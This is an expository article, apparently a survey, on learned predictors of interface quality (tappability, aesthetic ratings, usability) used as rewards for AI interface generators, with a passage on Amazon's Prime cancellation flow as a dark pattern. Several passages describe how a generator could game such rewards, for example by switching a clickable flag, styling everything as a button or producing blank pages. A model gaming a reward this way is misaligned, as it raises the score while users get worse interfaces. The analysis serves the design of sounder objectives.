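# Learned predictors of interface quality as objectives for automated UI design

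## Interfaces, quality scores and rewards

A user interface (UI) is the screen, or set of screens, through which a person uses software. Language models now write the code of whole interfaces from a short description, and anyone who trains or runs such a generator needs a way to tell its good pages from its bad ones. People can do this, but they are slow. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people with a background in design which of two working websites was more usable. Each comparison took about 55 seconds on average. The participants made 510 comparisons in total, but a training run can require many thousands.

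Researchers have therefore trained predictors, which are models that take a picture of an interface, or a record of someone using it, and estimate what people would think of it or do with it. A developer can use the resulting number as a reward, the quantity that training or selection is meant to increase. The quality of the resulting designs then depends heavily on what the number measures, and on whether it still measures the same thing once a generator has learned to raise it.

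### What a screenshot leaves out

A web page exists as code, as an image and as behaviour. The image shows colours, text, sizes and positions. The code contains things the image lacks, such as the descriptions that screen readers speak aloud to blind users, or the content below the bottom of the window. Behaviour appears only when someone runs the code and uses the page, so the image can't show whether a button marked "Save" actually saves.

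A score computed from one screenshot mostly measures visual design, whatever it is called. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) built *UIClip*, a model that scores screenshots. They searched published design guidelines for principles to train on, but many, including "error prevention" and "user control and freedom", could not be judged from one screenshot. They settled on four principles of visual design: contrast, repetition, alignment and proximity. Gao and colleagues worked with computer-use agents, models that operate software through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, so they could include faults that appear only in use, such as no response after a click, a dialog with no clear end, an action that cannot be undone, or information the user must remember from one screen to the next.

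### Usability and how people measure it

The standard definition of usability comes from ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018). It covers the effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction with which particular users pursue particular goals in a particular setting. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people reach their goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort, money or material they use relative to the results. Satisfaction is how well their physical, mental and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations. For someone paying a gas bill online, that means whether the right amount reached the right account, how long it took, and whether the experience was what they wanted.

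ISO treats usability as an outcome of use and explicitly not as an attribute of the product. The same form can be quick for a clerk who fills it in daily but very difficult for someone who uses it once a year. A predictor that receives only the form can at best estimate usability for an unspecified typical user. ISO also lists avoidance of harm, including financial harm, as a separate outcome, so an interface can be pleasant and efficient but cost its users money.

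The most direct way to measure usability is a usability test. A researcher recruits people from the intended audience, gives them tasks, and records who finishes, how long they take, where they go wrong and what they say about it. Wu, Peng and colleagues call this the most holistic method, but also slow and expensive. In heuristic evaluation, an expert inspects the interface against a short list of general principles and records the violations. This is cheaper because no users take part, but the result depends a good deal on the inspector. Gao and colleagues note that people who apply the same expert-written list find different problems.

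Companies with live traffic can also run A/B tests, which show each visitor one of two versions at random and compare a metric between the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the metric between large groups was probably caused by the version they saw. But the metric is usually an engagement metric, such as clicks, sign-ups, purchases or minutes spent, and nobody asks the visitors what they were trying to do.

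### Where engagement and experience part

Amazon's subscription service, Prime, is a well-documented but contested example. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, sued Amazon in June 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), customers could join Prime with one or two clicks, but until about April 2023 they needed at least six clicks, across four pages and fifteen options, to cancel on a computer. A button labelled "End Membership" opened a sequence that Amazon had named "Iliad", rather than ending the membership. The sequence showed a summary of the benefits the customer had used, then an offer to switch to annual payment, then a page with five choices, of which only the last cancelled immediately.

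Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites internal documents, obtained by the news site Insider, according to which cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the sequence. That is a success if the measure is retention. For subscribers who want to leave, it looks like a failure on two of ISO's components, since fewer of them reach the goal and those who do spend more effort on it. The 14% probably includes both people whom the reminder or the offer persuaded to stay and people who gave up or believed they had already cancelled. Both groups raise retention equally, so more traffic would not separate them.

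The FTC made a similar argument about sign-ups. In its amended complaint, it quoted a draft internal Amazon memo that rejected "clarifying" the sign-up process because of the "shock" to business performance. According to the law firm Katten, one of the FTC's trial lawyers said that sign-ups dropped whenever Amazon stopped the disputed practices, and that the company then quickly reversed the changes.

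Before trial, the judge found competing evidence on whether cancelling Prime was simple, Courthouse News reported. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, the week the trial opened, so no court decided the question. The FTC divides the settlement into a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million consumers. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that the company admitted no guilt and maintains that joining and leaving are clear and simple.

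A deceptive design, or dark pattern, is an interface that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Such a design can win an A/B test, so a predictor trained only on retention figures would probably rank a longer cancellation process above a shorter one.

### Scores before neural predictors: SUPPLE and ARNAULD

Programs were generating interfaces by optimising a score well before anyone trained a neural network to supply one. Gajos and Weld (2004), in *SUPPLE*, treated the design of an interface as a search for the version that costs its user the least effort. Their system took three inputs: a list of what the interface must let people do, a description of the device and its available widgets (controls such as sliders, checkboxes and tabs), and a trace, meaning a record of which functions a user operates and in what order. It assigned a widget to every function so as to minimise

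cost = sum over all recorded actions of (navigation effort + manipulation effort).

Navigation effort is the work of getting from the last control to the next one. Switching between tabs takes a click, while leaving the set of tabs adds no effort. A pop-up window takes one click to open and another to dismiss, but moving between controls inside it adds no effort. Manipulation effort depends on how well the widget suits the value, so a slider may take less effort than a drop-down list for setting a light level. Gajos and Weld specified these measures of effort by hand.

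One SUPPLE test case, a control panel for a classroom with three sets of lights, a vent, a projector and a screen, had more than 1.8 billion possible renderings. SUPPLE built each candidate one widget at a time and dropped a partial design as soon as even the most optimistic estimate for the remaining widgets could not make it better than the best complete design already found. This method guarantees the optimum, and in its most consistent configuration it finished within two seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. A later paper, *Automatically generating personalized user interfaces with Supple*, reports exact solutions in under a second for most cases, in spaces of up to 10^17 possible interfaces.

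The guarantee covers only the cost function, which counted effort alone. Gajos and Weld acknowledged that interface design has many conflicting goals, such as ease of learning and recovery from errors. A small comparison with human designers shows how much the design also depended on the trace. Four computer science students arranged paper widgets under the same size limits. One produced almost exactly SUPPLE's design. Another put all the light controls together in one tab, with less convenient widgets, because she expected people to adjust the lights together. Gajos and Weld then used the interface as she had imagined and fed the resulting trace to SUPPLE, which generated a layout equivalent to hers. Her design had differed from SUPPLE's mainly because she expected users to behave differently from the original trace. The study was informal and did not test whether anyone worked faster with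 either design.

As SUPPLE grew, its cost function came to include more than forty factors, each with a weight that someone had to set by hand, and to set again whenever a new kind of widget arrived. Gajos and Weld (2005), in *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization*, replaced the hand-setting with a tool named ARNAULD, which fitted the weights to a person's choices. The cost of an interface o was now

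cost(o) = u₁f₁(o) + u₂f₂(o) + … + uₖfₖ(o),

where each f records a property of the interface, such as the presence of a slider or the amount by which an image has shrunk, and each u is the weight to learn. ARNAULD showed the user two versions and asked which was better. Every answer became an inequality: if the user prefers o to o′, then cost(o′) must be at least cost(o). Someone who picks a horizontal slider over a drop-down list for a number has said that the weights attached to drop-down lists add up to at least as much as those attached to sliders. The tool then looked for weights that satisfied as many of these inequalities as possible, by as wide a margin as possible, and tolerated some contradictions. Solving for the weights took at most a fifth of a second.

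Two of the people who tried ARNAULD were SUPPLE developers who had first set all the weights by hand. Their answers to ARNAULD's questions contradicted their own hand-made functions 26% and 22% of the time. Two people are a small sample, but the result suggests that even experts who know what they like in a concrete case have trouble expressing it as numbers. This difficulty is the main argument for learning a score from examples.

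In simulation, ARNAULD needed about 25 questions to produce interfaces nearly as good as those from the true cost function, even when one answer in ten was wrong, provided it used the better of its methods for choosing questions. However, the simulated user's answers came from a cost function of the same form as the one ARNAULD was fitting, so the result shows that the method can recover weights, but not that a weighted sum of forty hand-picked properties captures what a person values in an interface. Wu, Peng and colleagues also note that such toolkits learn a specific user's preferences and do not carry over to general design tasks.

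### Three ways a score can drive a generator

SUPPLE could search its whole space because a person had listed the widgets in advance. A language model that writes free-form code has no such list, so developers use scores in other ways.

The simplest way to use a quality score as an objective is best-of-n selection, which generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, used a variant to prepare material for designers. They generated 32 web pages for each description and kept the eight that UIClip scored highest, which removed many of the obviously bad ones. Selection does not change the generator, and this limits both how much the output can improve and how much harm errors in the score can do. The highest-scoring of 32 independent candidates falls, on average, at about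 the 97th percentile of the generator's score distribution.

Fine-tuning on preference pairs changes the generator. A preference pair consists of two interfaces for the same description, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better interface's code relative to the worse one's. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues got their pairs from designers. A reward model, which is a predictor that supplies the reward, can produce pairs without designers by scoring two new candidates and marking the higher-scoring one as better. The supply of pairs is then almost unlimited, but the reward model's mistakes also enter the training data.

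In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a page, a browser renders it, the predictor scores it, and an update makes the generator more likely to produce high-scoring pages. This cycle repeats throughout training. Over many rounds, the pages can drift towards designs unlike any in the predictor's training data, where its scores are least reliable. Reinforcement learning therefore leaves the most room for over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has levelled off or begun to fall.

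### Labels and agreement

A predictor learns from labels, and the kind of label largely fixes what its score can mean.

| Label | Where it comes from | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion | People rate an interface or pick the better of two | A judgement, often formed without using the interface |
| Gaze | An eye tracker follows viewers | Where people look, but not whether they understand or like it |
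| Injected defect | A program damages an existing page | Which version is the damaged one |
| Expert edit | A designer repairs a flawed page | What that designer would change |
| Task outcome | A person or an agent attempts a task | Success, errors and time |
| A/B-test winner | A company shows two versions to live visitors | Which version raised the chosen metric |

Task outcomes come closest to measuring ISO's effectiveness and efficiency, if people perform the tasks or if an agent does and fails where people fail. Opinions come closest to measuring satisfaction, but ISO ties satisfaction to actual use, and a rater who has seen only a screenshot has to imagine using the interface. Injected defects can be generated in bulk without raters. Using them as labels assumes that the undamaged page was better, and a predictor trained on them learns only about the kinds of damage someone programmed.

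Studies that collect labels from people often report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than chance would predict.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the predictor gives the higher score to the interface people preferred. Random guessing gives 50%, and where raters often disagree, even an ideal predictor scores well below 100%.

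## Tappability: predicting what people think they can tap

Phone users constantly judge which parts of the screen will respond to a tap. They may mistakenly tap a picture that does nothing, or overlook a link because it looks like plain text. Designers call an action that an object makes possible an affordance, a term from psychology. *Bring Buttons Back* (2026) credits Gaver with dividing affordances into perceptible, hidden and false. An ordinary button has a perceptible affordance, the overlooked link has a hidden one, and the inert picture has a false one.

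Actual tappability is whether tapping an element does anything, while perceived tappability is whether people expect it to. Researchers have trained predictors of both, sometimes without distinguishing between them.

### Asking crowd workers

Swearngin and Li (2019), in *Modeling Mobile Interface Tappability Using Crowdsourcing and Deep Learning*, set out to predict which interface elements people perceive as tappable. They showed 743 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk still images of 3,470 screens from Rico, a public collection of Android app screens. The instructions defined an element as tappable if tapping it makes an action happen. Working only from these images, the workers clicked on marked elements, about six per screen, to label each one tappable or not tappable.

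This produced labels for 20,174 elements. For every element on each screen, Rico also stores a "clickable" flag that records whether the element responds to taps, so Swearngin and Li could compare the workers' expectations with the code. Workers labelled 39% of the non-clickable elements as tappable, and 10% of the clickable ones as not tappable. They did worst on non-clickable images, where only 45% of their labels were right. Size seems to have misled them too, because the clickable elements they missed were on average 1.9 times as large as those they recognised.

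The network received four kinds of information about each element:

- its words, condensed into 50 numbers that represent their meaning, and the number of words
- its type, such as button or checkbox, together with the clickable flag
- its position and size
- its pixels, and those of the whole screen, both shrunk to a fixed size

The output was a number between 0 and 1, and training pushed it towards 1 for elements that a worker had labelled tappable and towards 0 for the others. Where people disagree about similar elements, the training error is smallest when the output equals the share of people who would label them tappable. An output of 0.7 should therefore mean that roughly seven in ten people would think the element is tappable.

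A second round of labelling supports this reading. Swearngin and Li recruited 290 workers to label 2,000 new elements, with five workers labelling each one. All five agreed on only 58% of the elements, and Fleiss' kappa, an agreement measure read like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.52. The network's output tended to be near 0 or 1 where the workers agreed, and closer to 0.5 where they split. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone who wants a reward, because a graded score can reflect small improvements.

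The network's headline accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Precision, the share of elements predicted tappable that workers had also labelled tappable, was 90.2%. Recall, the share of worker-labelled tappable elements that the network found, was 87.0%. But workers had labelled about 71% of all elements tappable, so a program that always answered "tappable" would have had 71% precision and perfect recall. The clickable flag alone reached 89.9% precision and 79.6% recall, so the network's advantage over it was mostly about seven points of recall. The network was less reliable when it predicted "not tappable", since workers had labelled three in ten of those elements tappable.

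The flag is also a strange input for a model of perception, since the workers could not see it. It helps because most elements that respond to a tap also look as if they do. But the model was meant to find the exceptions, so its estimate of how an element looks should not depend on what the element does. A developer could raise an element's predicted tappability by switching the flag on, without changing how the element looks. A generator trained against this network could learn to do the same.

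Swearngin and Li built a tool, TapShoe, that highlights the elements whose predicted perception disagrees with the flag. They demonstrated it to seven professional designers, who liked it but wanted to see the probability for every element, including those it did not highlight. The designers also said they did not always want a yes-or-no answer. If a screen has a main action and a secondary one, they care more that people recognise the main one.

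### Pixels only

Schoop, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis*, kept only the image. Their network received a screenshot and a mask of the same size, with ones inside the element's bounding box and zeros elsewhere. It therefore had no access to the clickable flag and could assess a mock-up that had no code yet.

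They also collected new labels for 18,667 elements from Rico, each labeled by five workers. All five agreed on 44.4% of the elements, and four agreed on 31.5%. The remaining 24.1% split three to two, so the majority would have reversed if one of the three had answered differently.

To compare the two approaches, Schoop and colleagues rebuilt the 2019 network and tested it on the new labels, once with all its inputs and once with pixels alone.

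| Network | AUC | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 network, pixels only | 0.903 | 91.5% | 80.2% |
| 2019 network, all inputs | 0.844 | 91.7% | 84.5% |
| 2019 network, pixels only | 0.652 | 76.8% | 80.8% |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen tappable element scores higher than a randomly chosen non-tappable one. It matters more for a reward than precision or recall, because training a generator relies on comparing scores, while precision and recall depend on the chosen cut-off. The older network's AUC fell sharply without its non-visual inputs, so it had learned rather little about appearance. The comparison does not separate the effect of removing the flag from that of removing the words and element types.

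A designer can't tell from a probability alone what to change, so the system offered two kinds of explanation. One was a heat map of the regions that most influenced the prediction for a selected element. (This "saliency" is unrelated to the kind that describes where people look.) For a share price in a finance app, which the network gave a 36% chance of seeming tappable, the map highlighted the price itself but also the text of a navigation tab and a nearby icon. Schoop and colleagues warn that such maps show correlations, not causes.

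The other explanation was a set of ten similar elements from the training data, five that the network classified as tappable and five that it classified as not tappable. Many of the tappable elements resembling the share price had an icon or graphic beside them, so a designer could try adding one to make the price look tappable.

Thirteen professional designers, with an average of 11 years of experience, reviewed the system. Eleven considered it accurate, and seven saw it as a way to save time on user studies. They had not seen the workers' labels, so they were judging the predictions against their own expectations. At least five praised the similar examples. Two found the heat map useful, but four found it confusing or thought it needed better instructions. Four designers objected that one screen gives too little context. A logo, for example, may lead back to the home page from an inner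 page but do nothing on the home page. Another designer pointed out that real users explore by trial and error. Neither set of labels captures this exploration, because the workers were answering a question about a marked element and had no task to finish.

Larger models have improved little on the 2022 network. *MP-GUI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the 2022 labels as one of several benchmarks for vision-language models. After fine-tuning, the best models, with 7 to 18 billion parameters, had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 88. The precision and recall of the much smaller 2022 network imply an F1 of about 85.5. Disagreement among the raters probably explains much of this plateau. The paper calls the task "clickable prediction", but the labels record what five people thought was tappable in a picture, so a model could be right about the app and still be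 marked wrong.

### Tapping to find out

In *Never-ending Learning of User Interfaces*, Wu, Krosnick and colleagues (2023) collected labels of actual tappability by having software tap interface elements. Their system, the Never-ending UI Learner, installed free iPhone apps from a list of 6,461 and explored each for up to five minutes. Across all experiments, it ran for more than 5,000 device-hours and performed over half a million actions.

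Before each tap, the crawler took two screenshots five seconds apart to find any areas that were changing on their own, such as a video. It then tapped an element, waited for the screen to settle and took another screenshot. A separate model predicted whether the app had moved to a new screen. If not, the crawler compared the pixels before and after, ignoring the areas that were already changing, to detect smaller effects such as a ticked checkbox. People who watched recordings of 1,000 taps agreed with the crawler's result 93.4% of the time. The method would presumably miss a tap that only played a sound or saved a setting without changing the screen.

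The team then trained a model to predict the outcome from the screenshot taken before the tap. After five passes through the list of apps, its best F1 was 0.860. They also trained the same kind of model on an existing set of human-labelled iPhone screens. This second model scored 0.81 on that set's labels but only 0.60 on the crawler's.

Wu, Krosnick and colleagues conclude that the crawler's labels are better. Annotators with a screenshot have to guess from visual cues, and they disagree, so collecting several votes per element costs more money. The crawler tests whether an element is actually tappable. This argument is convincing for a screen reader that tells blind users which elements are buttons, because they need to know what the app will do.

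It does not carry over to perceived tappability. A worker who labels a decorative picture as tappable is wrong about the app, but the label correctly records how the picture looked to that worker. Replacing the label with the crawler's answer would erase the evidence that the picture misleads people. Wu, Krosnick and colleagues acknowledge that perceptual labels may be useful for giving designers feedback. The drop from 0.81 to 0.60 could then partly reflect how often real apps mislead people, although the two datasets may also differ in which screens and elements they contain.

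In *Explorer*, Chaimalas, Vyšniauskas and Brostow (2025) note that the Never-ending UI Learner's code and data are unavailable, and they released an open alternative for finding which elements respond. On a desktop computer, it moves the mouse across the screen and looks for places where hovering changes the picture. For websites and Android apps, it reads the interactive elements from the page code or from the information the app exposes to accessibility tools. Reading them this way is faster than tapping, but it relies on what the code declares. That would be a weakness with generated pages, where a button can exist in the code and still do nothing.

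Hidden affordances are common. In *GhostUI*, Kweon, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran software that tried six gestures on the main screens of 81 popular Android apps, and reviewed the 8,312 interactions it recorded. In 1,970 of these (24%), a gesture worked although nothing on the screen suggested it would. Most were swipes, long presses and other gestures that tappability models do not cover, but 596 were plain taps on blank space or on images without any visible cue. The researchers decided what counted as a cue themselves and agreed closely with one another, but users less familiar with apps might miss more cues.

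### Rewarding the match

None of these teams trained a generator on tappability, so what would happen is a matter of inference. The obvious reward, the total perceived tappability of a page, would be a bad one. It would rise whenever anything looked more like a button, including headings, photographs and borders. People need appearance and behaviour to match, and a simple measure of the failure to match is

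mismatch = sum over all elements of (p − a)²,

where p is the predicted perceived tappability of an element and a is its actual tappability, 1 if it responds and 0 if it does not. Squaring makes one badly misleading element count for more than several slightly ambiguous ones.

A hypothetical page has a working button, a working link that is hard to recognise, and a decorative picture that looks as if it would open something.

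| | Button (a = 1) | Link (a = 1) | Picture (a = 0) | Sum of p | Mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original page | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.86 |
| Everything styled as a button | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.91 |
| Link clearer, picture plainer | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.035 |

The original mismatch is 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.86. A generator that maximised the sum would choose the second version, which repairs the link but makes the picture more misleading and slightly increases the mismatch. The third version has the lowest sum of the three and almost no mismatch.

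In the formula, p and a need different sources. A predictor trained on people's expectations, preferably one that sees only pixels, can supply p, and a tap in the running page can supply a. If both came from the crawler's labels, the formula would compare predicted behaviour with actual behaviour and leave out people's expectations.

A generator can also lower the mismatch score without improving the page. Making the picture respond to taps reduces its share from 0.49 to 0.09 without changing its appearance. Sometimes that is the right repair, but it could also fill a page with pointless links. A blank page has no mismatch, so the score needs to be paired with a check that the page still offers everything it should. The score also treats every working element as equally important, unlike the designers who saw TapShoe. The predictor was trained on existing Android apps, so a generator strongly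 optimized against the score might find styles that the predictor rates as tappable but people do not.

Bias towards engagement is not much of a problem in the labels, because the workers had nothing to buy and the crawler recorded whether the screen changed, regardless of whether the change kept anyone in the app. The choice of formula matters more. Maximising the sum would favour fake buttons, a form of deceptive design. The mismatch score penalises them, and also penalises a working "cancel" link so faint that nobody recognises it, but it does not penalise a prominent, working button for a subscription that the user does not want.

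*Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Alse and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that could supply part of such a reward. The critic is a small vision-language model that checks a page's code and screenshots against 19 design principles. Mehta and colleagues trained it without crowdsourced labels, on about 10,000 generated pages in which a larger model had planted faults and confirmed that they were noticeable. Training raised its F1, pooled over all the principles, from 36% to 84%, and they propose using the critic as a reward for models that write interface code.

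One of the 19 principles, affordance, requires interactive elements to give clear signs of being interactive. The example violation is a clickable card with no visible cue. The definition covers hidden affordances but not false ones. Other principles penalise pages that give every call to action the same emphasis, and these might catch extreme cases. On the invented page, the obscure link would violate the affordance principle, but the misleading picture would not. If everything on the page looked like a button, nothing would violate it.

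## Aesthetics: predicting first-impression ratings

People can reliably judge a website's looks within 50 to 500 milliseconds, according to earlier experiments cited in *Predicting Users’ First Impressions of Website Aesthetics* (Reinecke, Yeh and colleagues, 2013). One volunteer can give sixty such ratings in ten minutes, and a predictor trained on them needs only a screenshot as input, so predicted ratings are a tempting reward for a generator.

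### Colourfulness and complexity

Reinecke and colleagues gathered their ratings on LabintheWild, a platform for online experiments with volunteers. They chose 450 websites, most of them little known, and included 20 Webby Award nominees. Each participant saw 30 screenshots for half a second each, rated them from 1 to 9, and then rated the same 30 again in a different order. Separate groups rated colourfulness (184 people), visual complexity (122) and appeal (242).

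The team first modelled perceived complexity and colourfulness from image statistics. For complexity, a program repeatedly split each screenshot along its blank strips until no piece had a visible divider left, then sorted the pieces into text and other content. The model was a weighted sum of the areas of text and other content, the numbers of pieces, text groups and images, and two colour measures. It explained 65% of the variance in the sites' average complexity ratings, where 0% would be no better than guessing the overall average each time. A similar model of colourfulness explained 78%. It made some odd errors, such as on a mostly white page that people found colourful because of a few bright buttons in the middle.

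The appeal model combined the two results. Leaving out the weights, it had the form

appeal = complexity + complexity² + colourfulness + colourfulness² + demographic adjustments + site effect + rater effect.

The squared terms allow appeal to peak at a middle value, and the demographic adjustments let the effects of complexity and colourfulness vary with age, gender and education. This model explained 48% of the variance in appeal, and complexity mattered far more than colourfulness.

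The last two terms are a problem when the model is used as a reward. The model fits the site effect, a correction for each website, from that website's own ratings, and it fits the rater effect from each person's ratings in the same way. A newly generated page has no ratings, so it has no site effect.

Reinecke and Gajos (2014), in *Quantifying Visual Preferences Around the World*, separated these contributions in a much larger study, with 39,975 volunteers from 179 countries, 430 websites and about 2.4 million ratings. Their full model explained 47% of the variance in individual ratings, while complexity, colourfulness and demographics alone explained 7%. A site's average rating is easier to predict, because individual ratings also vary with disagreement between people. For one person's reaction to a new page, the 7% is a better guide than the 47% to how well complexity and colourfulness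 predict it.

### Whose first impression

Averaged over all raters, appeal peaked at a complexity of 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 10 and a colourfulness of 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 9, but these peaks differed between audiences.

| Group | Preferred colourfulness | Preferred complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All participants | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Aged 31 to 40 | 5.6 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Over 50 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Men | 5.8 | 4.2 |
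| Women | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Education below high school | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Doctorate | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Preferences differed more between countries than between any of these groups. Preferred colourfulness was between 3.6 and 4.4 in Finland, Russia, France and Germany, but 7.6 in Macedonia. Russians preferred the simplest pages, with ratings peaking at a complexity of 2.5.

Some of these patterns may depend on the sample. In the 2013 study, people over 45 liked simple pages more than other age groups did, but in the 2014 study older people preferred more complex ones. Reinecke and Gajos attribute the reversal to a more varied and, on average, less educated set of participants. They also speculate that older users may be used to the text-heavy pages of the early web. If so, the preference is specific to a generation and will move into older age groups as that generation ages.

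A single global score has to average over all this, and the average depends on who took part. Under-20s gave one of the example sites 5.6 on average and another 3.0. People over 50 gave the same two sites 4.1 and 4.8. If w is the share of under-20s in a panel made up of these two groups, the first site wins when

5.6w + 4.1(1 − w) > 3.0w + 4.8(1 − w),

which holds for any w above about 0.21. A panel with a quarter of its members under 20 would therefore reverse the verdict of a panel with a tenth, although no individual had changed their mind. Even the Webby nominees, which designers often treat as models of good practice, averaged only between 4.2 and 6.6 in the 2013 study, and raters disagreed widely about them.

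Reinecke and Gajos conclude that designers who want to maximise appeal should personalise their pages. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) supports the premise that people differ in what they find appealing. It trained a vision-language model to answer as a particular person would and tested it on the LabintheWild ratings. The model's predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.66 when it was given the rater's own profile and at 0.52 when it was given a generic one. The average error was 0.88 points on the nine-point scale with the rater's profile and 1.16 with the generic one. A generator trained against the generic version would be optimised for a viewer who may not resemble any of the page's actual users.

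### From hand-built measures to pixels

Researchers can compute many properties besides colourfulness and complexity. *Aalto Interface Metrics (AIM)* (Oulasvirta, De Pascale et al., 2018) collects 17 such measures in one open-source service. A designer enters a web address, and the service takes a screenshot, divides it into elements, and returns each measure with a histogram comparing the page with others. Some measures concern colour, such as the number of distinct colours. Others estimate how easily people take in the page, based on its symmetry, contrast, white space or grid alignment. The rest predict where viewers look and how long they search, or show the page as a colour-blind person would see it.

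AIM reports the measures separately, which suits a designer who wants to know what to fix. A reward has to be a single number, so someone must weight the measures, either by hand, as with SUPPLE's costs, or by regression on people's ratings. In *Computation of Interface Aesthetics*, Miniukovich and De Angeli (2015) used regression on eight measures and explained up to 49% of the variance in the aesthetics of web pages, but at most 32% for iPhone apps, even with the app's genre as an extra input. An optimizer can also easily game any single hand-built measure. For example, a blank page maximizes white space, which is the share of the page that nothing covers.

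A neural network can learn its own features from the pixels. *A Deep Learning Model for the Assessment of the Visual Aesthetics* (de Souza Lima, Gresse von Wangenheim and colleagues, 2024) describes one for Android apps made with App Inventor, a tool for beginners to assemble apps from blocks. Volunteers rated the screenshots, and each screenshot's label was a central value of its ratings, rescaled to run from 0 (very ugly) to 1 (very beautiful). The researchers started from ResNet50, a 50-layer network already trained on general images. They first trained it on the app screenshots with its internal layers frozen, then trained all the layers. Training minimised the squared difference between the output and the label.

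The network's mean squared error was 0.022, or a typical error of about 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. On new screenshots, its scores correlated with people's at 0.9. A high correlation is easier to reach when quality varies widely, and beginners' apps probably range from very crude to quite polished. Candidates from one modern generator would differ much less, so a high correlation would be harder to reach.

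The figures are lower on the LabintheWild ratings. In *Predicting Rating Distributions of Website Aesthetics with Deep Learning for AI-Based Research*, Eisbach, Daugs and colleagues trained a network to predict the distribution of a page's ratings as well as their average. A page that everyone rates 5 has the same average as one that half the raters give 2 and half give 8, but a developer would want to treat them differently. Predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.75 in cross-validation, where the network was always tested on sites it had not trained on.

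Networks that read pixels are not always the most accurate. De Souza Lima and colleagues describe a comparison on about 2,700 web interfaces in which a small network given 32 computed measures had a lower error than one given the screenshots. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) warn that a high correlation on one dataset guarantees neither correct rankings of pairs nor good performance on other datasets. Their example is Webthetics, a network that reached a correlation of about 0.85 on its own dataset. To compare tools that generate websites, they relied on experts who chose between pages without knowing which tool had made them.

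### Scores that stay put when the page gets worse

*AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tests general-purpose vision-language models as judges of web page appearance. The researchers collected 1,395 pages and asked professional designers to rate them from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, including colour, typography and layout. They kept the ratings of 44 designers. The rank correlation between designers and leading models, averaged over the eight aspects, was 0.50 to 0.57. It was 0.13 for a smaller model built to judge the aesthetics of images. The designers worked from a rubric and example images, so their ratings are deliberate judgements rather than half-second impressions.

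Deng and colleagues then damaged pages in controlled ways, such as in their typography, spacing or colour, and kept only those where automatic checks confirmed that the damage was perceptible. Two models scored each page before and after the damage. The overall score was unchanged for 83.5% of pages with Qwen3.7-Plus and 86.4% with Qwen3.8-Max.

Tied scores matter more for training than the correlation does, because a generator gets the same reward for both versions even when one is better. The five-point scale probably causes some of the ties. The models could also detect differences that their scores didn't reflect. When shown both versions together, Qwen3.8-Max picked out the damaged one about 80% of the time and Qwen3.7-Plus about 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Asking a model which of two pages looks better may therefore give a more useful reward than asking it to grade each page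 alone.

### From beautiful to usable

Reinecke and colleagues did not claim that good looks imply good usability, though developers might accept a score for looks if that were true. They wrote that they had not intended their model to predict perceived usability or trustworthiness, but noted a "halo effect" by which people who find a site beautiful also tend to find it usable. Papachristos and Avouris report that viewers form fairly stable opinions of a site's usability from equally brief glimpses, before using it.

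In *What is beautiful is usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) tested whether the halo effect of beauty on perceived usability persists after people use an interface. Participants rated the beauty and usability of a simulated cash machine before and after using it. The researchers varied the attractiveness of the screen layout and, separately, how well the machine worked. The two ratings correlated strongly before and after use. After use, people still rated the more attractive machines as more usable, while the machine's actual usability had no such effect on the ratings.

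Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012) found a different result in *Is beautiful really usable?* Eighty people each used one of four versions of an online shop, which was either attractive or unattractive and either easy or hard to use. They rated the shop before and after searching it for particular products. Its attractiveness did not affect how usable they thought it was. People who had struggled with the shop rated it as less beautiful afterwards, apparently because it had frustrated them.

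The strength of the manipulations may explain the difference. Tuch and colleagues made the hard version of their shop very hard to use, and they limit their conclusion to such conditions. It seems plausible that looks influence people's opinions when an interface has small faults, but that bad experiences outweigh looks when the faults are serious.

Neither experiment supports using beauty as a stand-in for usability. In the cash-machine study, the attractive layouts did not work any better, because the researchers had set appearance and usability independently. The study mainly shows a problem with using ratings as training labels: if people's usability ratings follow appearance even after use, a predictor trained on them will partly learn appearance. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (Kong and Cao, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found generally weak links among effectiveness,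 efficiency and satisfaction, so even a good measure of satisfaction would be a poor predictor of whether people finish their tasks. However, Reinecke and Gajos cite an experiment in which an attractive design improved people's performance when usability was poor, which is a reason to value appearance even though it can't replace testing people on the task.

### Optimising a half-second judgement

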